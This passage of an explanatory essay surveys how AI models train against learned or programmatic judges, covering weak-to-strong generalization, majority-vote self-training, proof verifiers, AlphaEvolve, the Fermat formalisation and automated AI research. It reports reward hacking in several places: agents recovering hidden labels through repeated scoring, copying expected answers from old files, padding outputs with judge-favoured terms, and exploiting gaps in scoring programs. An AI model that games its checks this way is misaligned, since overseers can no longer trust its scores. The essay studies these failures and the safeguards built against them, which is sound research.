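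$$\sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{25-k} \approx 0.9996$$

A student that learns the majority label for the pattern therefore gets it right more than 99.9% of the time, even though about a fifth of its training labels are wrong.

Five such patterns make 125 cases, of which the judge mislabels 25. If the errors are scattered at random, the student will almost certainly learn all five patterns. If they all fall on one pattern, the student learns that pattern backwards and scores 80%, no better than the labels. The judge is 80% accurate either way, so its accuracy alone isn't enough to predict whether a student will beat it.

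Some of the programming runs by Plesner and colleagues show how a judge's random errors affect the student. When the judge accepted 5% of the wrong results and rejected 5% of the right ones, the student's best score was 0.892. With both error rates at 30%, it was 0.869. At 50%, where the judge's scores carried no information, it was 0.781. Raising the error rates from 5% to 30% therefore removed about a fifth of the gain over the uninformative judge, though the runs all used the same random seed.

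Averaging works only if the student groups cases by their shared pattern, because a student that memorises each case separately will copy the wrong labels too.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a large model can learn from a much weaker one. The team, at OpenAI, wanted a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

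$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42%. The supervisor's verdicts here are its own answers, so a student with a positive PGR is more accurate than the verdicts and also solves more than the supervisor can.

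PGR was positive in nearly every test with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some chess students scored lower after this training than before it, so the comparison should also include the student's starting accuracy.

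Results were weakest for reward models, which predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. This is discouraging for the loop because a learned judge has to do the same task.

The students could beat their supervisors because they already held much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels mainly had to bring it out. In a task with two options, let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $u$ the share of its right labels that the student follows, and $v$ the share of its wrong labels that the student follows. The student's accuracy is

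$$wu + (1-w)(1-v)$$

With $w = 0.7$, $u = 0.95$ and $v = 0.75$, the student is 74% accurate, four points better than its supervisor, even though it repeats three quarters of the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that students did copy their supervisors' errors, but that larger students copied fewer. They reduced the copying further by training the student partly on its own confident predictions:

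$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_{\text{weak}}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. The student's prediction is $f$, the weak label is $f_{\text{weak}}$, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helps only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the weak label, and on some tasks it had no effect or made results worse.

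The most useful experiments for understanding blind spots held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed which labels were wrong. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on the supervisor when they could reproduce its reasoning exactly. In an extreme version, the team added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, so students could simply copy it. PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

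So these students were sometimes right where their supervisor was wrong, but mostly when its errors were hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easy to imitate for a model that learned from human text. They also note that many of the tasks had probably appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data. This problem affects the image test less, because that student had learned from pictures without labels.

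### What later work on weak supervision has added

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and end up at 75%. It explains such gains by complementary knowledge. Training can combine what the two models know because they are right about different things.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors get through. Their student is a linear learner that can represent some patterns and not others. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and the rest, $e_{\text{out}}$, and let $A$ be the error the student would have if it trained on correct labels. The mean squared errors are then

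$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

The student outdoes its judge if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. It filters out the judge's errors that it can't represent and inherits the rest in full, including any blind spot simple enough for it to learn.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine whether the student has outdone its supervisor. In one of their constructions, two situations have the same unlabelled data, supervisor and student, but the student's error is lower than its supervisor's in one (8.25 against 11.25) and higher in the other (4.25 against 3.25). Distinguishing the two situations requires some correct labels.

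In other theories, the student has a built-in advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual advantages as greater capacity, stronger regularisation and early stopping, and asks whether a student with none of them could still outperform its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, in a simple kind of neural network, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so that halving the teacher's error quarters the student's. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

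The largest practical gain comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

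The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because correct labels leaked through the scoring. The agents could submit predictions for a PGR score as often as they liked. Some used this to pick lucky random seeds, and some recovered hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed. The best method transferred to mathematics and coding, which is evidence of a real improvement, but a second method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

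### From easy problems to hard ones

Another approach is to collect verdicts only where the judge is reliable and hope the skill carries over to harder problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained a judge of reasoning steps on human annotations for levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The judge then scored solutions to level 4 and 5 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against it reached 34.0% on the MATH500 test, and a 34-billion-parameter model that used it to choose among 1,024 solutions reached 52.5%.

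The outside information was the human annotation of easy problems. The results support the claim that a model can outdo its judge in a limited sense, since the annotations stopped at level 3. But MATH500 mixes all five levels, so the two scores don't measure performance on the hard problems separately. The test also provides little evidence about blind spots, because the supervision was sound on the problems it covered.

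Tests with finer steps in difficulty are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of language models. They split each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original. Burns and colleagues found a similar limit in chess. Training on easy puzzles helped on moderately harder ones, but on the hardest, models did no better than before, or slightly worse.

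The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which was the only method in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) that did not improve results on hard instances after training only on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues also note that *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found better transfer in judges than in models that solve problems, which fits the idea that checking is easier than solving.

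Human ratings of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models, so a set of "easy" problems chosen by people may already contain some that are hard for a model. Hard problems are still worth training on if someone can mark the answers. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on hard problems beat those trained on easier ones at every difficulty level tested.

### Learning from the model's own vote

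Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has no separate judge. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the majority-vote reward from the section on long runs to the test questions themselves, with 64 attempts per question and a new vote after each update. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 4.6% to 10.0%.

The trained models became more accurate than the original vote, which would be the natural ceiling because it supplied their labels. On a set of US competition problems, single answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up scoring more than 20 points higher than that model's original 16-answer vote. Single answers from the 7B model beat its original 64-answer vote on every benchmark.

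This is good evidence that a student can become more accurate than the verdicts it started from. It doesn't show that a student can beat its current judge, the vote, because the vote also improved and remained more accurate than single answers. The student probably improved because the vote stayed ahead of it. A vote averages out random errors, training makes single answers more like the vote, and the next vote starts from a better model.

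Zuo and colleagues' second explanation is that most rewards can be correct even when the vote picks the wrong answer. On AIME 2024, the vote gave the right label for only 37% of questions at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. If the most common answer to a hard question is wrong and makes up 17% of attempts, while the right answer makes up 5%, the vote scores 22% of attempts wrongly and correctly gives zero to the other 78%. But every attempt it rewards on that question is wrong. Correct zeros may limit the harm from wrong labels, but they can't teach the model the right answer, so most of the learning probably came from questions where the vote was right.

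The model received no answers from outside, but it did have the test questions and what it had learned in pretraining. Qwen's mathematics models are poor evidence here, since even random rewards raised the 7B model's score in earlier work. Some of the gain may also come from more responses finishing within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 26% to 71% while its responses shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072.

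TTRL can't be expected to correct errors when the model's most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these errors, which would remain even with unlimited samples, from those caused by drawing too few samples. They conclude that the lasting errors generally can't be identified without outside supervision, and their own method addresses only the effects of sampling. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers and stop common wrong ones from gaining votes. Without such outside checks, long training runs based on majority voting have collapsed.

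### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a check on the judge

A judge that improves during training can keep up with the model it scores as that model gets better. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a judge for proofs in ordinary language, which no exact checker can process. The judge lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, without needing a reference solution. It learned from proofs scored by mathematicians, drawn from 17,503 competition problems.

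The judge was at first rewarded only for giving the right score, so it could correctly give a flawed proof a low score while listing problems that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore also graded the judge's analyses, and the team trained a second judge on those grades to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the first judge's reward raised the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in scoring accuracy.

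The model that writes proofs also has to assess them. Leaving out a term for format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the model rates it as fatally flawed and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

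As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so the team had the judge read each new proof many times. If the judge found a serious problem in enough of these readings and the second judge confirmed the findings, the proof got the low score. If the second judge confirmed no problems, the proof got a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

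Repeated reading works well against random oversights. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a flaw in a proof, 64 readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But if the judge never detects that kind of flaw, more readings don't help, and the proof enters the next judge's training data as correct.

The final model, using a large search, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own judge.

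Experts marked both the proofs and the criticisms, so the outside information was substantial. The results show that a learned judge can support training at a very high level, but they include no comparison between the prover and its judge on any of the three measures. The same final model wrote and checked the proofs, so there was no weaker judge to outdo. The experts also didn't look for a kind of flaw that the judge always missed and the prover avoided.

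### Self-Trained Verification

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replace the experts' marks with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution often can when it is also given a correct one. They therefore have the model criticise solutions with the reference in view, then train a copy to produce the same criticism without the reference. They also reward the copy for accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones, based on the answer key.

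The judge then guided Qwen3-8B, whose weights stayed fixed, through up to 20 rounds of revision. On problems that Qwen3-8B had originally solved in fewer than a fifth of attempts, accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with about 20.6% using a judge without that training. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained judge, 2.1% with the untrained one and 1.5% without revision. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times larger, scored 8.0% on these questions without a judge.

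The trained judge was also harder to exploit. With an untrained judge, scores rose over the rounds but accuracy did not change, much as in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues. When the two judges accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained judge accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver itself inside this loop, starting with a model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The judge supplied criticism, but the reward still came from the answer key.

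| First answers, no judge present | Failed every earlier attempt | Solved in under a fifth of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the loop | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| After training in the loop | 14.7% | 47.7% |

Adding the same amount of ordinary training gave no gain. But much of the improvement didn't require the trained judge. When the solver criticised its own work without seeing reference solutions, average accuracy on first answers rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained judge. The judge mattered more after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with self-criticism and 43.3% with the judge.

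Because the answer key set the reward, a mistaken criticism could waste an attempt but couldn't get a wrong answer rewarded. The solver therefore never had to overcome its judge's verdicts, so the experiment can't show that a solver would be right where its judge is systematically wrong. It does show that a judge can help a model after right-or-wrong scores stop helping.

The study's closest test of a weak judge guiding a stronger solver used smaller judges. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter solver reached 26.4%, nearly the 27.4% it reached with a judge of its own size. This fits the idea that checking can be easier than solving, but the small judge had learned from reference solutions, and the test did not compare how many problems each judge could solve alone.

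## Reports from systems in use

Developers who use these loops in their daily work sometimes publish their successes and failures. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen outside an experiment. It can't show how often it happens, because developers rarely search for failures systematically and may miss many. It is also weak evidence of what caused the failure, because several parts of a working system often change at once.

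### An optimiser that learned its judge's vocabulary

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of automatic prompt search, mostly for agents that review contracts and compliance documents. A language model rewrote an agent's prompt, and the system ran the agent on test cases and kept the change if the pass rate didn't fall. Some scores came from human reviewers' decisions and others from learned judges. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes and reports eleven kinds, but the catalogue lists twelve.

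| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased judge | A judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and silently discarded errors, and called the error handling defensive |
| Faulty scoring software | The optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The software turned each unreadable verdict into a 3, and the average error improved from 0.96 to 0.92 |
| Wrong answer key | A bug marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt |
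| Reward hacking | Agents found the expected answers in old result files and copied them |

In the clearest case of gaming a learned judge, the judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Biddulph and Carroll had produced similar hacks with GEPA by giving it deliberately flawed scores, whereas the flaw in this judge was unintentional.

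Copying answers raised the agents' scores to 100% on six sets of cases. After Wahi removed the old files and the agents' file tools, the scores fell to between 35.3% and 88.9%. The missing tools may explain part of the drop, because some agents got stuck trying to open files. But the agents clearly copied answers, because one wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected string, and they passed a case that required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation.

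### Tuning the judge itself

Wahi also used prompt search on a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of a 15-item tuning subset but on only 51.9% of the full 54 items. The prompt may have been tailored to the subset, but the reference scores also came from different sources. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 items, and another model, tuned to their scores, labelled the other 39, so the 51.9% is not a measure of agreement with people. The tuning subset was probably the 15 items the engineers scored, in which case the judge agreed with the engineers on 12 of 15 items and with the other model on 16 of 39.

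Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement on the full set, which went from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement reached 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi treats this as the one reliable gain, but it comes from a single run and amounts to three more matches than with the original rubric.

### Safeguards that a judge can't overrule

Wahi's response was to let the learned judge advise while fixed rules had the last word. The system has five layers of protection:

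1. Agents run without file tools or access to old results.
2. The models that diagnose failures and draft changes can't apply them.
3. A program rejects any change that adds too many edits or examples, tells the agent to fetch files, or breaks the output format. A model's approval can't reverse the rejection.
4. If there are at least 20 cases, the system holds some back and never shows them to the optimiser.
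5. Each set includes an impossible case, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. Six were changes that had passed the rules and that a model had approved, but that lowered the score when the system reran the tests. One had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The log also includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that the system promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it.

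The best evidence of real improvement comes from one search on a set of 100 cases. It raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on the 19 held back. The safeguards' effect on the final prompts is unknown because Wahi didn't run the same searches without them.

The same judge scored the held-back cases, so they would probably not have exposed the preamble full of terms it favours. The model that approves changes can also be misled, because the optimiser gets up to three attempts and can read the earlier objections. A change accepted on the third attempt may therefore be more persuasive without being any better.

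### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, relies mainly on a scoring program written by the user. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. Take a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Show them to a language model with their scores, and have it propose edits.
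3. Apply the edits and run the scoring program on the result.
4. Store the new program with its score, so that later rounds can build on it.

The database favours high-scoring candidates but also keeps some variety, much as GEPA does with prompts. In a later system, *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the agent can also run its own experiments between scored attempts.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice over. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48, which works for complex numbers. Such a method is a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional table $T$ as a sum of simple terms, one per multiplication:

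$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{48} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

The table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, so anyone can verify the method by adding up the terms and comparing the result with the table entry by entry. The scoring program rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number, so a candidate with tiny errors could not pass as an exact solution.

Other problems are harder to score completely. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several, but it also exploited gaps in the scoring. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the scoring program checks only a grid of points. A search can then get a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points.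 *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which a program returned an unexpected type of data that caused the scoring function to give it a high score.

A formal proof can show that a result holds beyond the cases tested. For one problem about sets of points, Georgiev and colleagues scored constructions on many prime numbers, but those scores couldn't establish that a construction works for infinitely many primes. A second AI system then derived a proof for one construction, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

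Even a sound score can overstate progress. A Google team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the evolved designs improved less on the final tests than they had during the search. Gains from prompt search shrank in the same way.

### A proof built from 29,511 theorems

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2). They rewrote a version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. People occasionally set priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

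Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. Researchers from DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, built the platform with collaborators. The agents broke large theorems into smaller statements, checked one another's statements, and revised their proofs until Lean accepted them.

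The agents made many mistakes. On the ninth day they found that one statement was false as written, corrected it and finished that branch of the proof within three hours. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. These errors delayed the work but couldn't enter the proof, because Lean doesn't accept proofs of false statements, whereas a learned judge like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 might.

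The guarantee matters more as a proof gets longer, because small risks of error compound. Lean checked all 29,511 theorems behind the final one. If each had only an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the statements that proof depends on are true, so the team later rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. That build would have failed if any step were missing or relied on an assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

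### What the checker leaves open

A successful check in Lean means that the theorem, exactly as stated, follows from the axioms and definitions. Lean's reference manual states that the software can't determine whether the statement is the intended one. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide to checking claimed proofs, gives examples of the problem. Someone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a different statement, or redefine the whole numbers so that a different claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

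The risk is small for Fermat's theorem. The statement to prove is one line long, and a comparison tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file. The project also derives the version in Mathlib, the Lean community's mathematics library, whose maintainers have checked the wording. The remaining risks are a flaw in Lean's logic or a bug shared by all the checkers. The intermediate theorems need more care because several have famous names but cover only the special cases this proof needs, so other mathematicians can't cite them as the general results.

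Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so nothing in the loop rewarded readability. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project, and Mathlib would not accept the files as they are.

### Two readings of loops at AI developers

Developers also use these loops to build AI. One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve runs on. Whether such gains will compound is disputed.

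*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's research institute, describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

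For research decisions that can't be timed or checked as in that test, Anthropic used a copy of Claude as the judge. The team found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. The judge, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

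Anthropic acknowledges that choosing moments when people had gone wrong favours the models. To check the judge for bias, the team repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the model only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't favour Claude regardless of quality. It could still miss the same things as the models it was judging, and a check by people would be more convincing.

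In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models are speeding up AI research but expects the gains to shrink. Lambert argues that automated search optimizes one measure at a time, while a good model has to do well on many. A lower test loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and most of the difficulty in later training is in gaining the last few per cent without damaging other abilities. Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because similar models propose similar ideas and people have to supervise them. Lambert bases these arguments on experience and older attempts to automate model design and offers no new measurements, but the damage to untested abilities in the training runs described earlier supports the first argument.

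Both sides invoke Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $s = 52$, the overall speedup is 8.5 times, and no value of $s$ could take it past 10. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Lambert and Anthropic disagree about whether the slow share of the work will stay slow. Lambert expects researchers' intuition to remain the limit, while Anthropic thinks models may learn that too, and its main measured evidence is the 129 moments.

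Despite Lambert's doubts about large numbers of agents, dozens worked productively on one problem in the Fermat project, partly because Lean let each agent rely on proofs it hadn't written. But the project had a fixed goal and an existing proof to follow, which AI research rarely has. The duplicated lines also fit Lambert's prediction that adding agents increases repetition.
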